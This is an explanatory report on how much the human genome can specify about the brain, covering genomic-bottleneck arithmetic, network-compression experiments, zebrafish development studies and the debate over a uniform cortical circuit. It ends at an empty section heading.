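# What the Genome Specifies About the Brain: Learning Rules, Architecture, Rewards or Developmental Timing

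## How can a genome of a few hundred megabytes specify a brain?

The innate specification of the brain is the inherited information that determines, before any experience, how a brain grows and learns. In humans, most of it is in the genome, the DNA that a child gets from its parents, and some is in the egg cell and chemical marks on the DNA. The genome would take up less than a gigabyte, while a list of every connection in the brain would take up several hundred thousand gigabytes, so the genome cannot contain such a list. Researchers have proposed that it might instead contain rules by which connections change with experience, a layout of brain regions and the wiring between them, inborn drives and rewards, and a timetable of growth. These proposals are compatible, but how the inherited information is divided among them is still an open question.

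### Neurons, DNA and the parts of a learning network

The human brain has about 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons, cells that send brief electrical signals. About 10¹⁰ of them are in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. A neuron affects other neurons at synapses, contact points where it typically releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to send a signal. Each neuron has more than a thousand synapses, so the brain has at least 10¹⁴. Synapses differ in strength, and most neuroscientists think brains store what they learn largely by changing those strengths.

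DNA is a long chain of four kinds of units called bases. Genes are stretches of DNA that cells copy into RNA and, in most familiar cases, translate into proteins. Other stretches are regulatory, and proteins that attach to them turn genes up or down. A neuron and a liver cell carry essentially the same DNA but differ in which genes are active. Each cell divides, moves, grows fibres or dies in response to its own active genes and to chemicals from its neighbours. Although no part of the DNA is a drawing of a brain, one forms as many billions of cells do this together.

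Machine learning provides terms for describing what a genome might have to specify about a brain. An artificial neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, the counterpart of a synapse's strength. Whoever sets up such a network has to choose five things. The architecture is the network's parts, their sizes and how they connect. The initial weights are the strengths of the connections before training starts. The learning rule determines how each weight changes as data come in. The loss function measures how wrong the network's output is, and training aims to reduce that number. A program that learns by acting has a reward function instead, which training aims to increase. The training order, or curriculum, is the sequence in which material arrives or in which the network itself grows.

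These choices take up very little space compared with the weights that training produces. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador counts N + N² adjustable parameters in a network where each of N neurons connects to every other. Doubling the neurons therefore roughly quadruples the parameters, but it changes only one number in the program that creates the network.

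### The arithmetic

The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. There are four kinds of base, so each carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Some people give the figure as "3 gigabytes", as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did in December 2025 in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. That figure counts a whole byte for each base, four times what it needs. People carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical. A 2022 blog post, *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, puts the difference between one person's genome and a reference genome at about 4 megabytes.

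Much of the 775 megabytes appears to do nothing that matters to survival. Biologists estimate how much is functional by looking for bases where mutations have tended to disappear because they did harm. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammal genomes and looked for stretches without insertions or deletions that were too long to be due to chance. Functional DNA outside the genes is gained and lost over evolutionary time (only 2.2% of the human genome has stayed under selection in both humans and mice), so they used species at various evolutionary distances to extrapolate to the present. They estimated that 8.2% of the human genome, or 253 million bases, is functional, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%.

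The Zoonomia project compared far more genomes. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) aligned the genomes of 240 species and compared the pace of change along the human genome with the pace in ancient repeats, which stand in for DNA under no selection. At least 332 million bases, or 10.7% of the genome, had changed less than expected without selection. The geneticist Chris Ponting, who had worked on the earlier estimate, gives the same 332 million bases as 11.6% in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (2023), because he divides by 2.85 billion bases instead of 3.1 billion. The Zoonomia estimate, like the earlier one, is indirect. Christmas and colleagues could identify only 101 million of the constrained bases individually and inferred the rest from the overall distribution.

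A much larger figure, about 80%, comes from ENCODE, a project that catalogued biochemical activity along the genome. That figure includes DNA on which a cell does something measurable, such as copying it into RNA, even if losing that DNA would do no harm. Rands and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of it could be lost without affecting fitness, so the selection-based figures are the better guide to how much the genome specifies. At 2 bits per base, 253 million bases come to 63 megabytes and 332 million to 83 megabytes.

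Listing the brain's connections means identifying the neuron at the far end of each one, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, in a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. Zador multiplies this by 10¹⁴ synapses and gets 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits for the whole brain, not counting synaptic strengths. For the cortex alone, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives at least 10¹⁵ bits, which corresponds to about 3,000 synapses on each of 10¹⁰ neurons. The cortical figure is roughly 160,000 times the capacity of the entire genome and 1.5 million times the capacity of the bases that Zoonomia found under selection.

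### The genomic bottleneck as an argument

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The roundworm *C. elegans* does not have this problem. It has 302 neurons, so a full table of which neuron connects to which needs 302², or about 90,000 bits, and its genome has room for 200 million bits. A worm could therefore inherit its whole wiring diagram, and the diagram is much the same from one worm to the next within an inbred strain. A mammal's genome is too small to hold a full wiring diagram, and Zador concludes that it holds rules for wiring.

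It is hard to dispute that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, but this rules out little else. Only an arbitrary wiring, in which no connection gives any clue to another, would take all 10¹⁵ bits to specify, and real wiring is partly regular. The relevant measure for inheritance is description length, the number of bits in the shortest specification of a thing, given an agreed way of reading it. Shuvaev and colleagues relate the genomic bottleneck to this idea. A grid in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours can be described in one sentence, however large it is. Slightly longer rules can produce more complex wiring, for example by connecting neurons only to neighbours that carry a certain surface molecule, or by repeating one column of cells across a whole region. The genome also doesn't have to specify some of the 10¹⁵ bits, because experience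 and chance settle where many synapses end up. The arithmetic doesn't show how much of an adult's wiring is regular, how much is learned and how much is accidental.

Shuvaev and colleagues note that simple rules typically produce regular, repeating structure rather than the specialised knowledge behind a spider's web or a rat's fear of fox odour. They therefore tested how far artificial networks with useful abilities can be compressed.

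Zador suggests, more boldly, that the small size of the genome may be an advantage, because wiring rules that survive such compression are likely to be generic and so to work in new situations. To show that the limit is not forced on us, he notes that genomes can be far bigger, with one lungfish's more than 40 times the size of ours. This evidence seems weak, because a lungfish may well have no more functional DNA than a human does. The mathematician Warren Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, attributes such differences largely to DNA that copies itself and spreads through the genome without benefit to the animal. The zebrafish genome, for example, is over four times larger than the pufferfish genome, though the two fish have similar numbers of genes.

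### How much of the genome is about the brain?

The 63 to 83 megabytes are for the whole body. Estimating the brain's share requires further assumptions, none of which is supported by good measurements.

Some of the functional DNA is needed to keep any cell alive. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, pointed out to Patel that humans share much of this housekeeping machinery with yeast. Patel asked how many bases the brain takes, and Marblestone said he did not know. Yeast suggests a limit on how much of the total the housekeeping genes can account for. Its entire genome, which is enough for a complete working cell, is 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes, according to Smith's table. Even if the human versions of these genes are several times larger, excluding them reduces the total by perhaps 10 megabytes.

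The brain's share of the remainder matters more, but it is unclear what counts as that share, because many genes work in both the brain and other organs. A protein can also often do its job with many different sequences, so a base under selection may carry much less than 2 bits of functional information. Smith cites an experiment in which about one in 10¹¹ random chains of 80 amino acids (the units of proteins) could bind ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. It takes 346 bits to specify one exact chain of that length, but only about 37 to specify any chain that binds ATP.

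If 10 of 70 megabytes are set aside for housekeeping, a quarter of the rest is assigned to the brain, and each base is counted as half a bit instead of two, the brain's share is just under 4 megabytes. Assigning half of the rest to the brain gives 7.5 megabytes. Other fractions consistent with the evidence could give 1 megabyte or 30.

Published estimates vary just as widely. The futurist Ray Kurzweil started from about 800 megabytes for the whole genome, assumed that compression could reduce it to 50, and assigned half of that to the brain, giving 25 megabytes, or about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers reproduces this calculation to attack it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil had earlier put the useful information in the entire genome at 23 megabytes, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, which is less than he later gave the brain alone. His compression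 works mainly on repeated sequences, most of which the selection-based estimates already exclude, so applying both reductions to the same genome would count much of the same saving twice.

Smith instead estimated the number of bits in a cell's chemistry. He modeled a human cell as a system of equations for the concentrations of 23,000 gene products and 10,000 other substances, each affected by two others. He counted 0.66 million bits for which chemical affects which (the formula he prints gives about 0.96 million), 1.58 million for the strengths of the effects, and 0.16 million for the starting concentrations, for a total of 2.4 megabits. Treating the pieces of each gene as separate variables raised the total to 32.4 megabits. He allows for an error of a factor of three either way. The two totals equal about 0.3 and 4 megabytes, and they cover the whole human being, not just the brain.

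Smith then took 2% of each total, reasoning that humans and chimpanzees share about 98% of their DNA, and got 6 or 81 kilobytes. These figures estimate what separates a human mind from an animal one, and they leave out everything the two share. His totals are probably too low. Christmas and colleagues found that 80% of the individual bases they could identify as protected lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so much of the specification seems to concern when and where genes are active. Smith's assumption of two influences per chemical leaves little room for that.

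| What the estimate covers | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome | 6.2 billion | 775 MB |
| Bases under selection, Christmas and colleagues | 664 million | 83 MB |
| Bases under selection, Rands and colleagues | 506 million | 63 MB |
| The brain's part, Kurzweil | 200 million | 25 MB |
| Chemistry of a whole human, Smith | 2.4 to 32.4 million | 0.3 to 4 MB |
| List of connections in the cortex, Shuvaev and colleagues | 10¹⁵ | 125 million MB |
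| List of connections in the whole brain, Zador | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 460 million MB |

All of these figures are rough, but that hardly matters for the bottleneck argument, because even the whole genome falls short by a factor of more than 100,000.

Myers rejects the whole calculation. He argues that genes act only through cells and their development, so the genome is data and the program is the growth of the organism. Even a small protein such as RHEB, 184 amino acids long, cannot be understood without knowing what it does to other proteins in a living cell. His second reply, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Myers, 2010), adds that the size of a seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of the process it starts, just as the number of transistors in a processor does not limit the software that people write for it. Kurzweil answered that he had offered the calculation as evidence about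 how complex the brain's design is, never as a method for reverse-engineering it. He is right about what the bits measure. A description length always presupposes something to decode the description, in this case a fertilised egg, with working chemistry, in a womb. Whatever the adult brain contains beyond the genome's few hundred million functional bits has to come from that egg, its surroundings or chance, and in Myers's own analogy the software does come from outside the processor. But Myers is right that the egg contributes an enormous amount. A programmer who had the 25 megabytes and no cell to run them in would still have to supply everything that chemistry provides to an embryo, and the bit count does not measure how long it would take to find out how the brain works.

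### What the specification could contain

The genome might specify a learning rule, such as strengthening a synapse if the cells on both sides of it were active and dopamine arrived soon afterwards. It might specify architecture, such as where in the back of the cortex fibres carrying signals from the eyes end. It might specify a reward function that treats something small and dark skittering towards the body as bad, an example that Marblestone gave Patel. It might also specify developmental timing, such as a period of a few early months or years when the balance of input from the two eyes determines how much of the visual cortex each eye drives.

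An artificial network also has initial weights, which this report counts as part of architecture because in a brain the same developmental process determines which synapses exist and how strong they are at first. The defensive reaction of mice to a looming shape, which Zador cites as innate, presumably depends on both the wiring and the initial strengths.

The four categories also overlap. If the cells that produce neurons keep dividing for a little longer, this change in timing produces a larger cortex, which is a change in architecture. A critical period, when experience shapes a circuit far more than it does later, involves both timing and a learning rule whose strength varies with age. The learning rule that uses dopamine depends on architecture, because it works only where dopamine-releasing fibres reach. Rewards depend on wiring too. Marblestone argued to Patel that an inborn reaction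 to spiders requires particular neurons to find and connect to particular others without any learning, most likely because they carry matching molecules on their surfaces. One gene can contribute to several of these categories, so the genome can't be divided into four separate parts whose sizes could be added up.

The shortage of bits does not favour one candidate over the rest. Zador infers from it that the genome specifies wiring rules, while Patel takes it as a reason to believe in reward functions, since a reward function can be a single line of code and a thousand such lines take up almost no room. Marblestone guesses that the learning rule and the basic layout of the cortex take few bits to specify, and that most of the brain's inherited information goes into a large number of particular drives and reactions. If so, the learning rule could be a tiny part of the specification even though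 nothing else would work without it. Evidence about how many bits a component takes is therefore often weak evidence about how much the brain's abilities depend on it, and vice versa.

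## How much can inherited wiring do before any learning?

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rather than clever learning. His main evidence is how early animals develop skills. A colt walks within hours of birth, spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months. Artificial networks can need far more practice, and Zador mentions one that learned to answer questions about images from more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second would need almost four months without sleep to get that many answers. Animals may have better learning algorithms that find patterns in unlabelled sights and sounds, but Zador doubts that even the best of these could explain what animals do so soon after birth.

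Some innate behaviour is elaborate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in the length and complexity of their tunnels, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. To explain why evolution would favour such abilities, Zador imagines two species that are equally capable as adults. If one functions at 98% of its adult level from birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest, the first loses fewer young, breeds sooner and outcompetes the other. Learning is useful when the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

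Zador sees inherited wiring as a scaffold for learning. For example, rat pups have neurons that respond to particular places the first time they explore outside the nest, but the contents of the map these neurons form depend on where the pups go.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made a similar argument when talking to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. Karpathy attributed this to something "baked in" rather than to learning from rewards. He suggested that evolution has some way of encoding a brain's weights in DNA, and that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. Patel objected that DNA has no room to specify every synapse, so evolution seems more likely to have found an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. Karpathy conceded that the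 weights themselves cannot be in the DNA, but said there must be some "miraculous compression" along with inherited learning algorithms.

A zebra foal's ability to run soon after birth is weaker evidence for inherited wiring than it seems, because its neurons were already active during its roughly one year in the womb. In the retina, for example, waves of spontaneous activity before birth help refine the wiring of the visual system. An inherited learning rule could use such activity to tune the brain before birth, so the foal's ability to run could come from this early learning or from wiring that the genome specified directly.

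### Fish that grew up without brain activity

Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, distinguished between these explanations in zebrafish. When the scene around a zebrafish larva drifts sideways, the larva turns and swims along with it, which keeps it in place in a stream. The researchers kept embryos in tricaine, an anaesthetic that stops neurons from sending signals, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. This period starts before spontaneous activity normally begins and includes the days when the central nervous system forms.

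After washing out the drug, the researchers showed the fish moving stripes. The fish turned the right way 75% to 90% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and their neurons responded to motion much like those of normally raised fish. Fish raised in the dark without the drug turned correctly 94.9% of the time, compared with 96.7% for fish raised in normal light. The dark-raised fish were already 94% correct on the first trial, so they had hardly any time to learn the response during the test.

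Even after a long recovery, the anaesthetised fish never swam more than half as often as normal fish. Body deformities probably contributed, but the circuits that set the rhythm of swimming may also need activity to mature.

*Retina-derived signals control pace of neurogenesis in visual brain areas* reports a similar result for hunting. Researchers raised zebrafish without the mature cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain, then used light to switch on neurons that normally receive signals about prey. Four of these seven fish made the tail movement that turns a larva towards its prey, compared with five of seven normal fish. The samples are tiny, and wiring that works may still need refinement. According to *Functional Integration of Newborn Neurons in the Zebrafish Optic Tectum*, larvae kept in the dark for a time are still worse at catching prey long afterwards, and activity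 matters more in developing mammal brains than in developing fish brains. Still, inherited wiring can evidently produce at least one useful behaviour almost unaided.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues used pairs of artificial networks to study how much inherited information a working circuit needs, which the fish experiments don't measure. In each pair, a small "genomic" network generates the weights of a much larger network that performs a task.

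The simplest task is to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The large network has 784 input units, one for each pixel, 800 units in a middle layer and 10 output units, one for each digit. Every unit has a code of ten binary digits, which stands for the combination of molecules that a neuron carries. A pixel's code gives its horizontal and vertical position, while the middle-layer units are numbered from 1 to 800. The genomic network takes the codes of two connected units and outputs the weight between them. Repeating this for every connected pair produces all the weights.

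Training runs through 500 rounds of three steps:

1. The large network trains on 10,000 images by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error.
2. The genomic network trains to reproduce the weights that came out of step 1.
3. The genomic network's output replaces the large network's weights, and the next round starts from there.

Step 1 stands for learning within a lifetime and step 2 for evolution. The genomic network is too small to store every weight, so the rounds move the large network towards weights that a compact rule can reproduce. At the end, Shuvaev and colleagues generate the weights once more and test the large network on new images without further training. For deeper networks, they use a separate genomic network for each layer and introduce its output gradually.

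| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Before training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.37 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.37 million | 361-fold | 56% correct | 89% correct |
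| BeamRider, an Atari game | 3.3 million | 492-fold | near the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, simulated running | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | near the trained score | – |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on either set of images. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, accuracy fell to that level, so performance depended on which connections had which weights, not just on the overall distribution of weights. In the game BeamRider, performance stayed high with up to about 3,500-fold compression, and results were similar in SpaceInvaders. The BeamRider result is less impressive than the ratio makes it seem, because ordinary training only doubled a random network's score.

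Passing through the bottleneck did not make the CIFAR-10 networks learn faster, although Zador had expected inherited structure to do so. They started at a higher accuracy, then improved along the same curve as a network that had started from random weights and been trained to that accuracy.

Compression had mixed effects on learning a new task. A network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly from weights generated for digits than from random weights. Transfer from CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. Copying all the weights of an ordinary trained network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and weights from the genomic networks did equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. When only the first layer came from the old task, the compressed version had an advantage, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring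 the last two layers slowed learning, presumably because they were specific to the old categories. Early layers detect simple features useful in most images, so it makes sense that a compact rule for them carries over.

The best evidence that compression can improve a solution came from HalfCheetah. Ordinary networks often learned to tumble forwards or slide along on their backs, which earned as much reward as running, while the compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts and the others took much longer. However, the network was small and compressed only fivefold, so the genomic network still had over a thousand parameters to describe about six thousand.

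### Genes, cell types and repeated modules

Giving each neuron a code only loosely imitates biology. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, start from the idea that neurons connect when the proteins they make are compatible. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* illustrates how one rule can specify many connections, using neurons that each have five genes switched on or off. A single rule can connect every neuron in which genes 1 and 3 are on and 2 is off to every neuron in which 1 and 2 are on and 3 is off. There are four neurons of each kind, so the rule makes 16 connections.

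In the 2023 model, gene activity and connections can take any strength. The weights are

W = X O Yᵀ

where X lists how active each gene is in each sending neuron, Y does the same for the receiving neurons, and O contains the effect of every pair of genes on a connection. Gradient descent adjusts the gene activities and their effects, and the model then computes new weights from them. It never trains the weights directly, as Shuvaev and colleagues do.

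Specifying wiring through gene activity saves very little if the genome has to list that activity neuron by neuron. A one-layer digit classifier with 7,840 weights reaches 93% accuracy, and the model needed nine genes and 90% as many parameters to match it. The model became far more compact when the researchers placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's activity fade with distance from a centre, as the concentration of a chemical does in an embryo. Each gene then takes three numbers, two for its centre and one for its spread, however many neurons there are. A network with a middle layer, encoded this way, got above 80% accuracy with roughly 150 numbers, about 0.025% of its original parameters.

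Barabási and colleagues also tried a non-biological method that multiplies a fixed table of random numbers by a small learned table. It did about as well as the genes on the network with a middle layer. So the 4,000-fold figure mostly reflects how easy the digits are to classify, and is weak evidence for this particular way of wiring a brain. However, the spatial genes beat the random method in the one-layer classifier with the fewest parameters.

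The same model can also help with learning if the training selects for it. Barabási and colleagues adjusted the gene rules so that a network could learn to tell five unfamiliar written characters apart from one example of each, after two training steps. An ordinary network prepared in the same way got 89.5% right, a 10-fold compressed one 90.5%, and a 1,000-fold compressed one 83.2%. Prolonged training made the ordinary network worse, but not the compressed ones. Shuvaev and colleagues found a head start but no faster learning, perhaps because they had selected for performance before training, whereas evolution presumably selects for both.

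Real development is also partly random, which is one reason genetically identical animals differ. Lachi, Huang and colleagues include this randomness in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*. They sort neurons into cell types, and their model genome specifies only the average strength and the variability of connections between each pair of types. Each individual's wiring is then drawn at random. On digits and photographs, the exact wiring of Shuvaev and colleagues worked better at low compression, while the random wiring worked better at high compression.

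Lachi and colleagues had less success with movement. Before any training, their simulated four-legged "Ant" earned about 75% of the reward of an ordinary trained agent, and HalfCheetah earned about 45%. These networks had as many cell types as neurons in a layer, so compression cannot explain the shortfall. As the number of types fell, reward declined slowly, then steeply at around 16. Among 100 randomly drawn controllers for a walking robot, skill on rough ground was unrelated to skill on stairs, so a population of them would include some suited to each.

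A genome can also specify a network with less information by reusing a circuit. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from copies of one module of 20 to 80 neurons. The networks had to remember the last N digits in a stream of ones and zeros. In one task they reported whether the sum of the recent digits was odd or even, and in the other whether the latest digit matched earlier ones. Once a module could handle two digits with over 98% accuracy, the researchers froze its internal wiring and added copies one at a time for longer memories. They either trained the connections between each copy and the next directly or trained a small genomic network to generate them. They ran each combination of method and module size eight times.

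With direct training, every added module of 80 neurons brought 6,400 more weights to learn, while the size of the genomic network stayed almost constant as the memory grew. The wiring the genomic network generated was very regular. Two to six basic patterns could reconstruct 90% of the connections across the first 30 modules, whereas directly trained wiring required more than 25. Networks with modules smaller than 60 neurons also withstood random changes to their connections better if a genomic network had wired them. Some genomic networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting weights. This experiment is further from innate ability than the others, because the output connections kept learning throughout. It fits a brain that inherits a reusable circuit and then learns how to read its output.

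### From artificial networks to brains

These experiments make it plausible that a small genome could specify useful abilities, but they achieved far less compression than a brain needs. A list of the human cortex's connections would take more than 100,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, while the largest compression in these experiments was about 4,000-fold, on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. As compression increased, accuracy also dropped sooner on photographs than on digits. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should scale well because the number of bits needed to give each neuron its own code grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need codes of just 37 bits. But this is only the minimum input size for a genomic network, and it doesn't show that a network that small could generate a brain that does anything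 useful.

The ratios also leave out some of the information needed to specify the networks. The photograph networks had a convolutional layout, in which each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image and units at different positions share weights. Researchers designed this layout by hand, and the ratios don't count it. They don't count the codes that label the neurons either. Chemical gradients could fairly easily give neurons in the retina something like coordinates, but an embryo would need some way to give 800 neurons in a middle layer 800 different labels.

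Gradient descent is a bigger departure from nature. Shuvaev and colleagues use what the large network learns in one generation to directly change the genome of the next, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. In nature, what an animal learns does not determine which way its genes change. They argue that the outcome can still be similar, because if learning a behaviour quickly helps animals survive, natural selection can gradually make that behaviour innate. That seems right in principle, but it does not show that evolution could find the same compact solutions in the time available. Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, did use an evolutionary algorithm, and their results suggest that developmental rules can improve how well evolved networks learn. Their task was simple conditioning, in which a network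 learns from reward which response to make.

Even if evolution could find a compact solution, it may not be the one brains use. Testing whether brains use it requires fitting wiring rules to real connections. The protein-matching model behind the work of Barabási and colleagues has reproduced part of the wiring of *C. elegans*, but the worm's genome is large enough to list all its connections without a compact rule. *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* fits wiring rules to measured connections in the part of the rat cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Its rules use anatomical features, such as the contact sites along neurons' fibres, to predict whether two neurons connect. Those features are products of development, and perhaps of experience, so even a short rule that fits the data would leave out the information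 needed to grow them.

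## Is the cortex one repeated learning machine or a set of specialised regions?

Hamidi and colleagues gave their networks longer memories by adding copies of one module. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex consists of copies of one module. His module was the column, a narrow group of neurons that runs from the surface of the cortex to its underside. He thought every column processed its input in the same way. A region's function would then depend on where its input comes from and where its output goes. According to *The life of the cortical column*, he wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex".

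The opposing view, evolved modularity, is that natural selection shaped different parts of the cortex for different problems, such as recognising faces, judging quantities or understanding speech.

Besides a common circuit, the genome could specify four kinds of thing about the cortex:

- an area map, meaning where each region lies and how large it is
- long-range wiring between regions, and between the cortex and the rest of the brain
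- hyperparameters, the machine-learning term for settings chosen before training, such as the number of units in a layer
- content, meaning initial connections that already amount to knowledge, such as a template of a face

Someone who believes in a common circuit can accept the first three, so the dispute is mostly about content.

### How uniform is the cortex?

Mountcastle relied on counts by other researchers, who had found about 110 neurons in a small cylinder of cortex wherever they looked. Later evidence shows more variation between areas. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, most areas have 80 to 120 neurons in such a cylinder, but the primary visual cortex of primates (V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes) has about 270. In macaques and marmosets, certain neurons have sparse receiving branches in V1 and more complex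 ones in each successive visual area.

Columns are also hard to find under a microscope. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* reports that neurons' responses change abruptly about every half millimetre, but stained tissue shows no borders at those points. Mountcastle then proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, whose neurons were supposed to connect mainly with one another. Better methods showed that about 90% of their synapses are with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre outside the minicolumn.

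These findings are evidence against identical, separate columns. They are weaker evidence against a common algorithm, since two artificial networks can learn in the same way with different numbers of units. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, treats the differences between areas as hyperparameters, meaning settings of a shared learning algorithm. He points out that the cortex changes gradually from parts with three layers of neurons to parts with six. That makes sense if evolution adjusted those settings, but it would be odd if the three-layer and six-layer parts ran unrelated algorithms. He expects that anyone who understood one area in detail would be well on the way to understanding the rest. Nobody yet understands an area well enough to test this.

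### Learning from scratch

Byrnes also goes further than Mountcastle, arguing that three parts of the brain produce useless output at first and become useful only by learning during the animal's life: the cortex, the striatum (which lies beneath the cortex and helps to select actions) and the cerebellum (which lies at the back of the brain and helps to coordinate movement). He calls them the learning subsystem and estimates that they make up more than 90% of the human brain. The rest is chiefly the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small region above it. Byrnes calls this the steering subsystem, and he thinks it works from birth and supplies the drives and rewards that guide the learning subsystem.

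Learning from scratch rules out only useful content at the start, so it differs from the theory of the mind as a blank slate. A convolutional network with random weights cannot recognise anything, but its layout already reflects the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern is worth detecting wherever it appears. These assumptions let it learn to classify pictures far more easily than a network that connects every unit to every pixel. A cortex could likewise inherit a great deal of information about how to learn and none about what the world contains. It also need not be uniform. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit his definition of learning from scratch.

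It also doesn't rule out innate behaviour. Mice have a brainstem circuit that can detect an approaching bird and make them run without the cortex. The anaesthetised zebrafish that followed moving stripes are also consistent with it, because the circuits for that response are mostly in the fish's midbrain and hindbrain. Byrnes also imagines a bird that inherits a sense of how a good song should sound but has to learn to sing it by trial and error. All birds of the species would learn much the same song.

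One of Byrnes's arguments is that the adult cortex uses similar-looking circuits to see, hear, plan and control movement. He sees no explanation except learning for how such similar circuits do such different things. One type of artificial network can likewise learn to produce text, images or music, depending on its training data.

Another argument concerns the cerebellum's granule cells, which are tiny and extremely numerous. Each combines a few nearby signals, and Byrnes thinks it is largely random which ones a cell receives. If so, the genome could not specify useful connection strengths for the next set of neurons, because each granule cell would respond to different things in different animals. The argument seems good wherever the wiring is random. A critic who discussed it with Byrnes was willing to accept it for the cerebellum and part of the fly brain, but doubted that wiring in the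 cortex is random in this way.

### Sight in the auditory cortex, touch in the visual cortex

If a region's input determines what it does, giving it another region's input should change its function. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested this in ferrets. One day after the ferrets were born, they destroyed one of the normal targets of fibres from the eye and cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so visual signals reached the auditory cortex.

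Neurons in V1 typically respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles, and all the angles meet at points called pinwheels. In the adult rewired ferrets, neurons in the auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angle as neurons in a normal V1. Connections within the auditory cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot labelled about 12 patches of connected cells, as in V1, compared with about 4 in normal auditory cortex. However, the map of angles was cruder than in V1, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5. This may be due to inherited properties of the auditory cortex, but Sharma and colleagues note that the rewired cortex received its signals mostly from a different class of retinal cell than V1 does, so the input could also be responsible.

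The ferrets could use this pathway to see. In related experiments, when only the rewired pathway could detect a light, they responded to it as a light, not a sound. They could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though not as well as through the normal pathway.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, deny that such experiments show one region taking over another's function. They would require evidence of a new input, a new computation and the animal's use of that computation. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex did abolish the ferrets' response to light, but an animal can detect a light without a map of angles, so this result does not show that the ferrets used the map. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the auditory cortex applied a general computation it already had to a new kind of signal. This is a reasonable objection to the word "reorganisation",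 but it fits Mountcastle's proposal that cortical areas share a computation.

In people born blind, visual areas become active when they read Braille by touch. Parts of these areas also respond to spoken language, more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. Sighted people show a similar effect, so these findings may not mean that the visual cortex can learn almost anything. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports that after sighted adults were taught Braille, reading by touch came to activate their visual cortex, including an area that normally responds to printed words. Disrupting that area with magnetic pulses made their Braille reading less accurate.

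An adult brain is unlikely to have grown new long-range pathways for this. Makin and Krakauer argue that much of the cortex already receives signals from several senses, and that losing one sense strengthens the others' existing connections. They describe a similar case in mice, in which a stroke destroyed the patch of cortex devoted to one whisker. Some neurons in the neighbouring patches, which seemed to take over its function, had responded to that whisker all along. Their responses grew stronger when researchers plucked the other whiskers, but no additional neurons began responding to that whisker. The findings in blind people therefore support the idea that the cortex is flexible, but they are weaker evidence for a common circuit than the ferret experiments, because visual areas may have had connections suited to touch and language from the start.

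### Newborns move without much help from the cortex

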